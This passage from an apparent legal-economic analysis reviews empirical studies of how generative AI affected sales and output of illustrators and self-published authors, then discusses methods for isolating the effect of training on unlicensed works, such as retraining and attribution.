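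Goldberg and Lam estimated most changes in logarithms. A logarithmic change of b equals a proportional change of e^b − 1, and the difference between the two grows with the size of the change. The 39% rise in total sales they report is logarithmic and converts to about 48%. The table gives their main results after the same conversion.

| Outcome, per month | Between the announcement and the admission of AI pictures | After the admission |
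|---|---|---|
| All new pictures | −11% | +119% |
| New human-made pictures | −14% | −20% |
| All active artists | −14% | +89% |
| Artists publishing human-made pictures | −16% | −22% |
| All sales | −11% | +48% |
| Sales of human-made pictures | −13% | −32% |

Sales of human-made pictures fell by about a third while the market as a whole grew. The marketplace charges the same price for nearly every picture, so licence revenue from human-made pictures should have fallen by about the same proportion.

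The fall in sales of human-made pictures is a more robust finding than the growth in total sales. Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold, but not when or how often, so they assumed each sale happened in the month the picture was published. When they spread the sales over later months instead, sales of human-made pictures still fell by about 34%, but the growth in total sales shrank to 13%.

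The estimated loss would be too large if artists who gave up on ordinary subjects moved to branded ones. Goldberg and Lam checked for this by giving more weight to the branded markets whose pictures least resembled the ordinary ones, and their results hardly changed.

Buyers gained some variety. Goldberg and Lam used software to turn each picture into a list of numbers describing its content, then measured how much those numbers varied among the new pictures in each market. The variation grew by about 6% overall but shrank by about 4% among human-made pictures. To measure quality, they trained a model on earlier sales to predict which pictures would sell. New pictures scored about 1% higher, but this gain is small and the model predicts sales only moderately well.

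Sales of human artists' pictures fell by about 38% in large markets and 23% in small ones, so illustrators who specialize in niche subjects may be safer than those who paint popular ones. Goldberg and Lam warn that niche markets are particularly at risk. Their warning holds for the AI share of new pictures, because AI output grew fastest in small markets, but not for human artists' sales.

These lost licences are better evidence of a conflict with normal exploitation than lost commissions are, but Goldberg and Lam counted sales of newly published pictures. Most of those pictures were probably too new for the competing generators to have trained on them, so the measured loss is largely in sales of pictures that no developer had yet copied. To find out whether the copied pictures lost value, a court would need sales records for pictures that were on the site before the generators appeared.

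### Uploads and attention on Pixiv

Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Viewing is free, and illustrators use the site to find fans who may later pay for a subscription, a book or a custom picture. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies what happened there after 3 October 2022, when the American company behind NovelAI launched an image generator specialising in anime characters.

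By November 2022, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics. A comic has to show a character with the same hair and clothes in every panel, but the generator could give a different result each time. Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the comparison group. They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. They ended the study period in March 2023 because Pixiv changed its rules on AI pictures soon afterwards.

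Illustrators' monthly uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. Excluding the few AI-generated pictures they posted, the fall was 11.3%. The two groups had followed similar trends for eight months before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of the established illustrators switched to posting mostly AI pictures, although others may have used AI for sketches without anyone knowing.

Kim and colleagues report a larger fall, 14.3%, for commercial illustrators, meaning those who usually linked to sites where they sold things. The comparison group, rather than lost business, explains this larger fall. Commercial comic artists increased their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists, while commercial illustrators increased theirs by about 6% relative to other illustrators. The illustrators with the most money at stake therefore did not cut back more than the amateurs.

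The most prolific 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least prolific half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced illustrators with their drawings. They also point out that studies of prominent artists will tend to exaggerate the average fall in uploads.

Bookmarks are better evidence of demand than uploads because viewers control them. Pixiv records the date of each bookmark. After the launch, the monthly number of bookmarks per human-made illustration fell by between 28.5% and 32.4% relative to comics, depending on the method. Some of this relative fall may have come from viewers who were tired of AI illustrations and switched to comics. If so, the switch raised bookmarks for comics, the comparison group, and the estimated fall is too large.

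Kim and colleagues also tested whether AI pictures were taking the attention directly. For each of the main franchises on Pixiv, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. The ratio was close to zero for the comic series *Jujutsu Kaisen* and highest for the game *Genshin Impact*.

Illustrations lost more bookmarks in franchises with more AI pictures. The estimates imply that a franchise with a ratio of 0.5 ended up with about 45% fewer bookmarks per illustration than one with a ratio of zero, again relative to comics. A general loss of interest in illustration would not produce this pattern. For uploads, the difference is only about 7%, and a link at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in thirteen if there were no real link.

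Almost 90% of the AI pictures came from people who joined after the launch. New illustrators who mainly used AI posted about 15 pictures a month, while established illustrators posted fewer than two. The illustrators most exposed to this competition began to avoid the search tags that AI users favoured and drew characters from a wider range of franchises.

There is good evidence that generated pictures took attention from human ones on Pixiv. How much money this cost illustrators is unknown, because Kim and colleagues did not observe anyone's income and followed the market for only six months. The legal question is also complicated because only about 26% of the illustrations were original. The rest were fan art of characters such as Pikachu, and a court may hesitate to protect income that an illustrator earns from characters someone else owns.

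### Withdrawal in protest

An illustrator may post less because nobody looks at her pictures any more, or because she does not want AI developers to copy them. Only the first is displacement, but both look the same in a count of uploads.

DeviantArt, one of the oldest and largest online art sites, introduced an image generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022. It also made every artwork on the site available for AI training by default. Many artists were furious, and DeviantArt announced two days later that it had reversed the default. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 artists who made crafts such as jewellery and dolls. DeviantArt had featured work by every artist in both groups before 2021, and none of them posted AI pictures.

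Relative to the craft artists, the digital artists published 21% fewer works after the change. Lin's alternative calculations give a fall of 10% to 19%. Since these were prominent artists, the average DeviantArt user probably cut back less.

Lin then looked at 1,467 of these artists who also had professional Instagram accounts. The digital artists among them published 24% fewer works on DeviantArt but only 6% fewer on Instagram, and the Instagram change was not statistically significant. If they had been giving up art because they were losing customers to AI, their Instagram output should have fallen too. Lin concludes that they were producing as much as before but keeping some of it off DeviantArt.

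The margin of error for the Instagram result runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 8%, so artists may have cut back moderately there as well. Lin also found no clear change in views per work on DeviantArt, but that estimate's margin of error runs from a fall of 24% to a rise of 37%. Even so, protest seems the most likely explanation for most of the drop. Lin (2025), in slides also called *Hiding From Generative AI*, attributes it to anger or fear of future competition.

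Lin describes two other studies that support this. On the art site Lofter, artists published 40% to 50% fewer works after the site added an AI generator, and their output did not return to its old level after the site removed it. On a stock photography site, photographers cut their uploads by 40% after the site included their pictures in a dataset for AI research. Releasing a dataset adds no pictures to the market, so competition cannot easily explain the photographers' reaction.

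An illustrator who withholds her work to keep it out of training data gets less exposure and perhaps fewer commissions, and other artists have less to learn from. This may be a real harm, but a withheld picture is not a lost sale, and a court should not add it to the losses from substitution. Unusually, the harm comes from training itself rather than from the model's output. Its size depends on what artists fear, and an opt-out they trusted might remove much of it.

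Some artists probably withdrew from the stock marketplace too. Human artists were already publishing 14% fewer pictures there before the site admitted any AI pictures, so at least some of the fall in output came from anticipation, protest or competition elsewhere. The share of new human-made pictures that sold is a clearer sign of displacement. It was down by 1.8 percentage points during that period and by 5.6 points after AI pictures arrived. Withdrawal should, if anything, raise this share, because fewer human pictures would be competing for the same buyers.

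The loss of bookmarks on Pixiv also points to displacement, since an artist's protest does not stop viewers from bookmarking the pictures she still posts. The fall in uploads could reflect both displacement and protest.

### A commission market that grew

Three days after NovelAI launched its image generator, hackers leaked the model, and anyone with a suitable computer could run it for free. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied the leak's effect on Mihuashi, China's leading platform for commissioned art, where few people had used foreign image generators before. They compared orders for *tachie*, full-length portraits of anime characters, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought the model could not do well.

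They report that prices for the portraits fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These are also logarithmic figures, because if they were ordinary percentages, the changes in price and orders would have reduced revenue by about 20%. In ordinary percentages, prices fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%.

This is the opposite of what happened to human artists on the stock marketplace, and to image work on Upwork, where earnings fell. One possible reason is that the artists on Mihuashi adopted the tool themselves. An artist who can generate a draft and correct it by hand can charge less and accept more orders. On Pixiv, where the same model caused most of the change, hardly any established illustrators switched to working mainly with AI.

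Zhang and colleagues found that artists who had registered on Mihuashi before the leak won 97% of the completed orders after it, and concluded that AI-using newcomers had not taken over. That is a fair conclusion about newcomers, but the study did not measure how many artists used AI, and the established artists could have been using the leaked model as well.

Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders, which do not allow commercial use. Personal orders rose to about 19 times their previous number, and their average price fell by 63%. Commercial orders rose by 48%, and their average price fell by only 9%. A student who orders a cheap portrait of her favourite game character may never have considered paying the old price, so her order adds to the market without replacing an existing one. Such orders also lower the average price, even if existing clients pay the same as before.

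The data end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak. Zhang and colleagues suggest that customers still needed artists because generators could not make small corrections on request. That reason is much weaker now, and customers who can make the right portrait themselves do not place an order. Kim and colleagues note that the image feature OpenAI released with GPT-4o in March 2025 could already transform an existing picture into another style.

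The 76% growth is also in total revenue, not income per artist. Mihuashi takes 5% of each order, so it gains when total revenue grows, no matter who does the work or how long it takes. With prices 47% lower, an artist needs about 1.9 times as many orders to earn the same income. If she draws everything by hand and each portrait takes as long as before, her hourly pay has almost halved. If 76% more artists were sharing the revenue, average income would not have changed.

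The size of the effect is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues calculated revenue from the lowest price each client offered, and clients completed only about a third of their orders. Among completed orders alone, prices still fell by 39% and revenue still rose by 97%. More seriously, they compared only two categories, so a promotion for cheap character portraits in October 2022, for example, would count as an effect of AI. Having only two categories also makes their published margins of error, which are practically zero, meaningless.

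The Mihuashi study makes it plausible that AI can expand the market for cheap custom art, at least while customers still need an artist's help. It gives little reassurance to illustrators who work for publishers. Even if the growth was real, the new orders may not have gone to the artists who lost old ones.

### What illustrators report

Many picture-book illustrators get their work directly from publishers, and no platform records it. Researchers can survey these illustrators and ask why a client left, but the people who answer may not be typical.

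In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. The comics website downthetubes reported in 2024 that 37% of illustrators said AI had reduced their income. According to The Bookseller, 787 people responded, about 6% of the membership, and many of them were novelists, translators or journalists. The illustrators' percentages therefore come from a fairly small group who chose to reply.

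*Brave New World?*, a 2026 report covered by Creative Boom, comes from a coalition that includes the Society of Authors and the Association of Illustrators. Digital Camera World says it draws on surveys of 10,000 creators. The figures for illustrators that Publishers Weekly quotes from it almost certainly come from the 2024 survey, because they are the same 26% and 37%. They therefore don't independently confirm the 2024 results or describe the market in 2026.

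The Association of Illustrators also ran a survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration* (2026), through an open online form, and asked people to share it with other illustrators, agents and graduates. The Association invited answers from illustrators whom AI has not affected, but in the form's introduction it mentions reduced fees and style imitation, and says the answers will support campaigning. People who have lost work have more reason to spend ten minutes filling in the form. Because anyone with the link can respond, nobody can calculate a response rate.

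A survey of photographers shows how much nonresponse can matter. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that about 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members responded. If none of the other 2,400 had lost work, the share among all members would be about 12%, and if all of them had, it would be about 92%. The respondents' income also rose by 10% over the year. Photographers can lose jobs to AI and still earn more overall, so the 58% figure is not an estimate of lost income.

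Illustrators may also blame AI for a decline that began earlier. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, found that British visual artists' median self-employed income fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023. Image generators were widely available for only the last year or so of that period, so most of the fall must have other causes.

These surveys show which illustrators say they are losing work and how clients explain their decisions, which could help in designing a levy. They cannot measure how far the market has fallen, and a developer's lawyer could easily challenge anyone who used them in court for that purpose.

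### How the results bear on the legal tests

| Outcome | Direction | Legal relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of human-made stock pictures | Down about 32% | The best evidence here of harm to normal exploitation and under the fourth factor, but mostly for pictures too new to have been in the training data |
| New human-made stock pictures | Down about 20% | Mixed, because most of the fall began before the site admitted AI pictures |
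| Total sales and variety on the stock marketplace | Up | A benefit to buyers that does not repay human artists |
| Bookmarks per illustration on Pixiv | Down 28.5% to 32.4% | Good evidence that AI pictures compete for attention, and useful for functional substitution, but not a measure of lost income |
| Uploads by illustrators on Pixiv | Down about 10% | Weak evidence of market harm, because displacement and protest may both contribute |
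| Digital artists' publications on DeviantArt | Down about 21% | Mostly withdrawal, so a possible cost of training but not a lost sale |
| Character portraits on Mihuashi | Prices down 47%, orders up 235%, revenue up 76% | Evidence against a general collapse in demand, but no guide to income per artist or to losses on existing pictures |
| Illustrators who told the Society of Authors they had lost work | 26% in January 2024 | Possible support for unreasonable prejudice and a levy, but no basis for calculating a loss |

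## Measuring dilution in the market for books

The authors who sued Meta lost partly because they had no evidence that books written with Llama were taking sales from theirs. A July 2026 study offers such evidence, and the authors suing OpenAI tried to use it. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how self-published novels sold on Amazon as AI-written ones arrived. Jane Ginsburg, one of the study's four authors, teaches at Columbia Law School.

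### AI's share of the market

Chakrabarty and colleagues chose genre fiction, such as romance, crime and fantasy, because its readers repeatedly seek out familiar plots. Self-publishing a novel on Amazon costs almost nothing and doesn't require an editor's approval.

The study drew a random sample of 15,000 books from all self-published genre ebooks released between January 2023 and March 2026, after excluding those with practically no sales. Of the sampled books, 14,419 had usable sales data. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales up to June 2026.

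They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, an AI detector that labels a book passage by passage. Books with no flagged passages counted as having "no AI text". Books with up to 25% of passages flagged had "light" AI text, and the rest had "substantial" AI text. The table covers sales up to 90 days after release, including pre-orders. The last column is each group's share of revenue divided by its share of titles.

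| Group | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Revenue per title (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 1.15 |
| Light AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 0.95 |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 0.57 |

A book with substantial AI text therefore earned about half as much as a book with none. Still, the share of all sales in the sample going to such books rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the spring of 2026, and the most successful one took in $643,000 in its first year. No book in the sample came with a notice about whether it contained AI text.

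The 25% cutoff is arbitrary, so Chakrabarty and colleagues tried others. With a 10% cutoff, the substantial group made up 24.9% of titles and 16.1% of sales. With a 50% cutoff, it made up 15.0% of titles and 7.9% of sales. Its share of sales was smaller than its share of titles at every cutoff.

### Revenue per book

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared growth in the number of books with growth in revenue, because a large share of sales does not by itself show that human authors lost anything. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of titles in the sample that sold at least one copy in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, while unit sales grew 7.3-fold and revenue 8.9-fold.

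Average revenue per selling title is total revenue divided by the number of selling titles, so it changed by a factor of 8.9 ÷ 19.2, or 0.46, which is a fall of 54%.

That figure is poor evidence of dilution, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Every book in the sample was new in the first quarter, but most were old by 2026, and old books usually sell less.

In a hypothetical market without AI, authors release 100 books every quarter. Each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter on sale and $200 in every later one. In the market's first quarter, 100 books earn $100,000. In the thirteenth, 100 new books and 1,200 old ones together earn $340,000. The number of selling titles has grown 13-fold but revenue only 3.4-fold, so average revenue per title has fallen by 74%, although no author is worse off than before.

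Growth from such a small base is also weak evidence of whether the whole market grew. The data leave out novels released before 2023, and some of the 8.9-fold growth probably came from readers who would otherwise have bought those older books.

Chakrabarty and colleagues made a better comparison by measuring each book's revenue up to 90 days after release, so that 2025 books had as much time to sell as 2023 books. On this measure, revenue per selling book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres.

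#### Why a change in mix does not explain the fall

An average can fall just because lower earners join the group. If 100 human-written novels earn $1,000 each and 25 AI-written novels then enter the market and earn $490 each, the average drops from $1,000 to $898, even though the human authors have lost nothing.

To rule this out, Chakrabarty and colleagues repeated the comparison using only books with no AI text. Revenue per book still fell, this time in seven of eight genres. This is the study's most important result, because low-earning AI books cannot directly lower an average that excludes them. If each genre were independently as likely to rise as to fall, at least seven would fall only about 3.5% of the time. But the genres share many readers, so they are not independent.

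The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror novels, where revenue per book with no AI text rose by 35%. AI text appeared later and was less common in these novels than in any other genre. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump in self-publishing would have hurt fantasy too, so AI is the more likely cause of the decline in other genres.

### Other explanations for the fall

Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons "associational". They have no comparison group unaffected by AI, and the genres differ in many ways besides their exposure to it. A fashion for fantasy novels could have produced the same exception. The timing also fits their explanation poorly, because revenue per book rose in 2024 for all three groups before falling in 2025, while AI's share of new releases grew throughout.

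They also report that books with no AI text held about 88% of the top places in the genres and months with the least AI, and about 63% in those with the most. The top places are the 25 best-ranked books in their own sample, not Amazon's bestseller lists. Because the number of places is fixed, an AI-written novel that reached the top 25 by finding entirely new readers would still push another book out, so the drop from 88% to 63% doesn't show that human authors lost sales.

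Human-written books outsold AI-written ones by a smaller margin in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service for borrowing ebooks. The difference was 8.5 percentage points of sales. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, so one would expect cheap, plentiful books to do best there. Chakrabarty and colleagues do not treat the smaller margin as a causal effect of the service, and their sales data do not separate borrowed books from bought ones. They calculated revenue by multiplying units by price, so their figures may differ a good deal from what authors were paid.

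#### More human competition

New human-written novels also dilute other authors' income, and the sample contains many of them. The sample's catalogue grew 38.3-fold, which implies that about 376 of its books came out in the first quarter of 2023. At that rate, 13 quarters would have produced about 4,900 books instead of 14,419. Of the roughly 9,500 extra books, at most 30% had substantial AI text, and at most 56% had any AI text.

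Books with no detected AI text made up at least 44% of the extra competition. The calculation depends on one quarter that may have been unusually quiet, but it gives reason to doubt that AI caused the whole fall in revenue.

The 2025 books with no AI text did not all come from the people who wrote the 2023 books, so the mix of human authors may also have changed. If many of the 2025 books were first novels by unknown writers, average earnings would fall even if every established author earned as much as before.

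#### Detector errors

In the tests that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. Even this low false alarm rate matters, because a single flagged passage moves a novel out of the "no AI text" group. If every novel had 200 passages and the rate applied separately to each passage, about 8% of novels written entirely by humans would end up in the light group. Almost none would reach the substantial group, which requires more than a quarter of passages to be flagged.

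Missed AI text would damage the main result more, because it puts low-earning AI books back into the group meant to exclude them. But the effect is fairly small. If a tenth of the 2025 group were undetected AI books that earned half as much as the others, the group's average would be about 5% too low. Moving the 25% line does not test for this problem, because the group with no AI text depends on the line at zero.

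The evidence makes dilution in self-published genre fiction plausible, but it does not establish how much of the fall AI caused. The launch-window comparison is a reasonable start. The next step would be to compare established authors in genres with more and less AI, using several years of sales from before ChatGPT as a baseline.

### What readers gained

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) examines what the new books were worth to readers. It covers all 30 of Amazon's ebook categories, including nonfiction. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025.

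They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram. The share of books in which it detected AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. These shares are higher than in Chakrabarty and colleagues' genre fiction study partly because AI was more common in travel guides and computer books than in romance, and because that study excluded books that hardly sold.

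Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales data, so they measured how much people used a book by its number of ratings, adjusted for the book's age. AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than human-written ones in the same category and month. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

They then estimated consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay. Using a model of how readers choose among books, they compared the full list of new releases with the same list minus the AI books. The AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily they assume readers swap one book for another. In a later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they describe the gain only as modest.

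Seven percent is a small gain from a tripling of new releases, and it goes to readers, not authors. The calculation also treats the set of human-written books as fixed. If AI had discouraged someone from writing a good novel, that novel would be absent from both lists, and the model would not count the loss.

#### Whether human authors lost out

Reimers and Waldfogel looked for such losses separately and found none. The number of human-written books and their use both stayed about the same. Authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT came out released more books from 2024 onwards. The later revision adds that these authors' output without AI remained stable, which suggests that they wrote most of the extra books with AI.

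Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that they studied how AI books affect other books, while Reimers and Waldfogel studied how AI books perform. This is only partly right, because Reimers and Waldfogel also examined human-written books and established authors.

The two sets of results can both be true, because an author may write as many books as before and earn less from each one. The studies also use different kinds of average. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided total revenue by the number of books, so a few bestsellers can dominate the result. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of ratings, which gives much more weight to ordinary books.

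Suppose nine novels earn $100 each and a tenth earns $10,000. If the bestseller's revenue halves, average revenue falls by 46%, but an average based on logarithms falls by only about 7%. Dilution that mainly hurt successful authors would therefore be easy to miss in a study that uses logarithms, though it would be obvious in one that uses average revenue.

The stable number of human-written books also counts against the idea that extra human competition caused the fall in revenue. But that number covers all of Amazon's categories, and the trend in self-published romance may have been different. The revenue figures are more relevant to a claim about lost income than ratings or the number of books an author writes. Reimers and Waldfogel have the better evidence on whether AI has driven human authors out of publishing, and it suggests that this had not happened by the end of 2025.

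### The barred study in the OpenAI case

Chakrabarty was also an expert witness for the authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Those authors submitted a supplemental report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski, and sought to rely on Chakrabarty's paper. The companies asked Judge Stein to strike the report and bar use of the paper.

The companies alleged that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the research. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reports that OpenAI's allegation concerned lawyers from Susman Godfrey. The plaintiffs and the paper's authors denied the funding claim in sworn declarations, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026).

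On 2 October 2026 the plaintiffs told the court they would no longer rely on the paper. Four days later, Stein granted the companies' motion "without opposition" in a one-paragraph order. He struck Lasinski's supplemental report and barred the plaintiffs in two class actions, *Authors Guild* and *Alter*, from citing or relying on the paper.

Stein did not decide whether the paper's methods were sound or whether the plaintiffs' lawyers had paid for it, and the order did not address any other evidence of market harm. The plaintiffs' decision to drop the paper does not show that its figures are wrong, since lawyers also abandon evidence for tactical reasons. Other courts can still consider the paper.

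Whoever is right about the funding, the study's other ties to interested parties are a reason to want an independent check. Its lead author worked for one side, and its sales data came from a large publisher, which has an interest in how courts treat AI training. Chakrabarty and colleagues have published their code, but their agreement with the publisher forbids them to release the daily sales data.

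#### What evidence remains

The study would have helped these plaintiffs less than its title suggests. It covers self-published novels released since 2023, while the plaintiffs include famous authors such as George R.R. Martin and Jonathan Franzen, whose books OpenAI copied to train earlier models. A fall in revenue for new self-published romances does not show that sales of *A Game of Thrones* fell.

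OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, studied the plaintiffs' books. According to OpenAI's brief, he found no systematic fall in their sales trend after OpenAI's products came out, and no significant effect on the prices he examined. He also compared more than 100 of the books with a group of books that OpenAI had not used for training, and found no significant difference in sales trends.

That last comparison cannot rule out dilution, because AI-generated novels could be taking readers from both groups. Leonard also left out some books because they sold too little, although Judge Chhabria expected dilution to hurt lesser-known books most. The sales trends are more useful, and they suggest that well-known authors had not yet lost much.

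OpenAI stresses that the plaintiffs have no empirical analysis of their own. The class plaintiffs answer in their brief (Authors Guild, 2026) that they do not need "empirical data", because OpenAI has the burden of proof and courts often rely on logical inference. They cite the case against the Internet Archive, in which the Second Circuit accepted that widespread free copying of books would harm the market for those books.

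The inference was easier in that case because the Internet Archive was giving readers complete digital copies of the disputed books. It is much harder to work out by logic alone how many readers would choose a different, machine-written novel instead.

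## Separating the effect of training from the effect of the technology

Even if a court accepts that AI cost the hypothetical illustration market $230,000 a month, a developer can reply that it could have trained its generator on pictures it had permission to use, and that illustrators would have lost most of that money anyway. Judge Chhabria ruled against the authors suing Meta partly because they had not addressed this point.

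### The training contribution

The effect of the unlicensed copying is the difference between two losses:

training contribution = loss with the actual model − loss with a model built without the disputed works

If a "clean" generator, trained only on licensed and public-domain pictures, would have caused 80% of the $230,000 monthly loss, illustrators would have lost $184,000 a month without any unlicensed copying. The remaining $46,000 a month is the loss attributable to training on unlicensed pictures.

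The 80% is invented, and in a real case it would probably be the least certain number in the calculation. The comparison with mural painting gave a total loss of $190,000 to $270,000. If the clean generator would have caused 80% of that loss, training caused $38,000 to $54,000 of it. But if the loss is $230,000 and the clean generator could have caused anywhere from 50% to 95% of it, the amount caused by training ranges from $11,500 to $115,000.

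The analyst also has to decide what else would have been different without the copying. If only one developer leaves out the disputed pictures, clients can switch to a rival's generator that was trained on them, and illustrators lose almost as much as before. Every developer could then say that its own copying made no difference. Because the fourth factor covers the effect of widespread conduct, the better comparison is with a market in which none of the competing generators was trained on the pictures.

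The training contribution also depends on when a clean generator would have arrived. If it would have arrived a year later, illustrators would have kept the full $230,000 a month for that year, or $2.76 million, and the training contribution would drop to $46,000 a month only afterwards.

Alternatively, the developer might have bought licences and built the same generator. Illustrators would then have lost the same commissions, so the training contribution is zero and the loss is the unpaid licence fees. A court that counts those fees should not also count the $46,000, because the two figures rest on different assumptions about what the developer would have done.

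### One illustrator's pictures or everyone's

Suppose a model needs about 1,000 watercolour animals to learn to paint them well, and its training data contains 50,000. Leaving out any one illustrator's 300 pictures would change nothing, but the generator might lose most of its customers in picture-book publishing if all 50,000 were left out. Each illustrator's contribution is therefore zero when measured alone, even though together they account for the whole $46,000.

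The case for judging each work separately starts from copyright being an individual right. The American statute refers to "the copyrighted work", and an illustrator cannot sue over pictures that belong to someone else. Sag's brief cites *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026), in which Dai and Gifford found that removing any one artist from an image model's training data often has little effect on a generated picture.

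Dai and Gifford also point out the awkward consequence that a developer could get around copyright by copying on a large enough scale. Someone who copied 1,000 pictures might be responsible for measurable harm, while someone who copied a billion would not be. The developer's records could still prove that it had copied a particular picture, but not that the copying cost the illustrator anything.

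Developers also weaken the case for judging each work separately when they explain why they need so many works. Meta argued that effective training required copying entire books. Judge Chhabria noted that this argument counted against Meta on the fourth fair use factor, because a model trained on books is more likely to be able to write competing ones.

It seems right to judge the works together when deciding whether the training was lawful. The clean model should be trained without any of the pictures that the developer copied under the same exception or fair use defence, because the developer had no other permission to use them. Dividing the money is a separate problem. If the 1,000 illustrators in the invented market owned all the disputed pictures, splitting $46,000 a month equally would give each of them $46 a month.

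### Training the model again without the works

Leave-out retraining, the most direct way to measure the effect of particular works on a model, means training the model again without them and comparing the results. The National Library of Norway and two universities did this at the request of the country's culture ministry, which was considering how to compensate authors.

For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 language models using 270,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Two of the models, one trained with protected books and newspapers and one without, took 50,000 GPU-hours each. At that rate, training 1,000 models that each leave out a different author would take 50 million GPU-hours.

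Protected books and newspapers together raised the average test score by 6.73%. In further training by de la Rosa and colleagues, newspapers alone raised the score by 6.37% and fiction alone lowered it by 1.40%.

That last figure is weak evidence about fiction writing, because the tests covered skills such as translation, summarising and reading comprehension. A novelist's opponent in court would probably quote it anyway. The model with added fiction did especially well at producing varied text, and de la Rosa and colleagues want better tests of creative writing. Some of the 6.73% gain may have come from having more text of any kind, because the larger dataset had twice as many words.

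Retraining can also mislead if the starting model has already been trained on similar works. When the Norwegian team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model, the protected works made very little difference. Extra text may stop helping a model that has already been trained on a lot of it, or Mistral may already have been trained on similar books and newspapers. The team could not tell which explanation was right because Mistral's developer had not disclosed the model's training data.

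Even a perfect retraining experiment measures how the model's output changes, not how that change affects the market. A generator that scores 7% lower may displace almost all the same commissions if publishers only need a picture that is good enough, but hardly any if the lower score means its foxes look slightly wrong.

### Removing one artist without retraining

Dai and Gifford, two computer scientists at MIT, avoided retraining by building each image model out of smaller components, each trained on a different selection of pictures. The model averages the components' predictions. To remove an artist's work, the researchers switch off every component trained on it. They choose the selections so that at least one of the components still running was trained on each other artist's work.

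This takes much less computation than retraining. Twenty components can form 184,756 different sets of ten, so in principle that many pictures could each have their own set, and the researchers could remove any one picture without training anything new. But the method works only for models built this way from the start, so a court could not use it on an ordinary commercial generator.

They built 24 such models, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. For each generated picture, they measured the largest change they could cause by removing a single image, person or artist from the training data. This change got smaller as the training set grew.

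A model trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture that most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a painting attributed to Robert Campin. The picture changed a great deal when Dai and Gifford removed Campin's work from the training data. Another model, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated a picture that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but it hardly changed when they removed everything by Jones. They suspect that large collections contain the same useful features many times over, as in the example of the watercolour animals.

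As a check, training 1,280 models from scratch, each with one image left out, produced the same pattern. Those models were trained on small pictures of handwritten digits, and a repeat with small pictures of clothing agreed. Of the 24 main models, only two were used to test the removal of whole artists, and the tests with text prompts used photographs of faces. These tests don't settle what happens when a publisher types an illustrator's name and asks for a badger. If her loose outlines appear in nobody else's work, they are not redundant, and the result may depend heavily on her pictures.

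Dai and Gifford say that their findings do not rule out tracing an output to a larger group of works. The study is strong evidence against most claims that one artist's work caused a particular picture, but it is not evidence that training on all artists' work together contributes little to the output.

### Influence estimates and similarity search

Influence estimates replace retraining with a calculation for each training picture. A typical method calculates how much adjusting the model slightly towards a training picture would change the model's error on the generated picture. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) presents attribution as a way to value copyrighted training pictures and pay the people who supplied them.

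These estimates are most believable for small changes, and removing every protected picture is a very large change. Dai (2023) avoided them because people dispute what they mean and because no good benchmark existed for checking them on diffusion models. Researchers usually test attribution methods by removing large groups of influential pictures together. A method can pass that test and still fail to identify the one artist whose work mattered. A levy that paid artists according to influence scores could therefore look precise while distributing much of the money almost at random.

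Similarity search requires the fewest resources of any method. Software compares the generated picture with every picture in the training data and returns the closest matches. This is useful for finding near copies, where a court can see the resemblance for itself. It is a poor test of cause because two pictures of a castle on a hill look alike whether or not one helped to produce the other. The Thomas Jones landscape, for example, was the closest match to a picture that would have existed without him. Dai and Gifford found that such false attributions became more common as training sets grew.

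#### Rare phrases in successful novels

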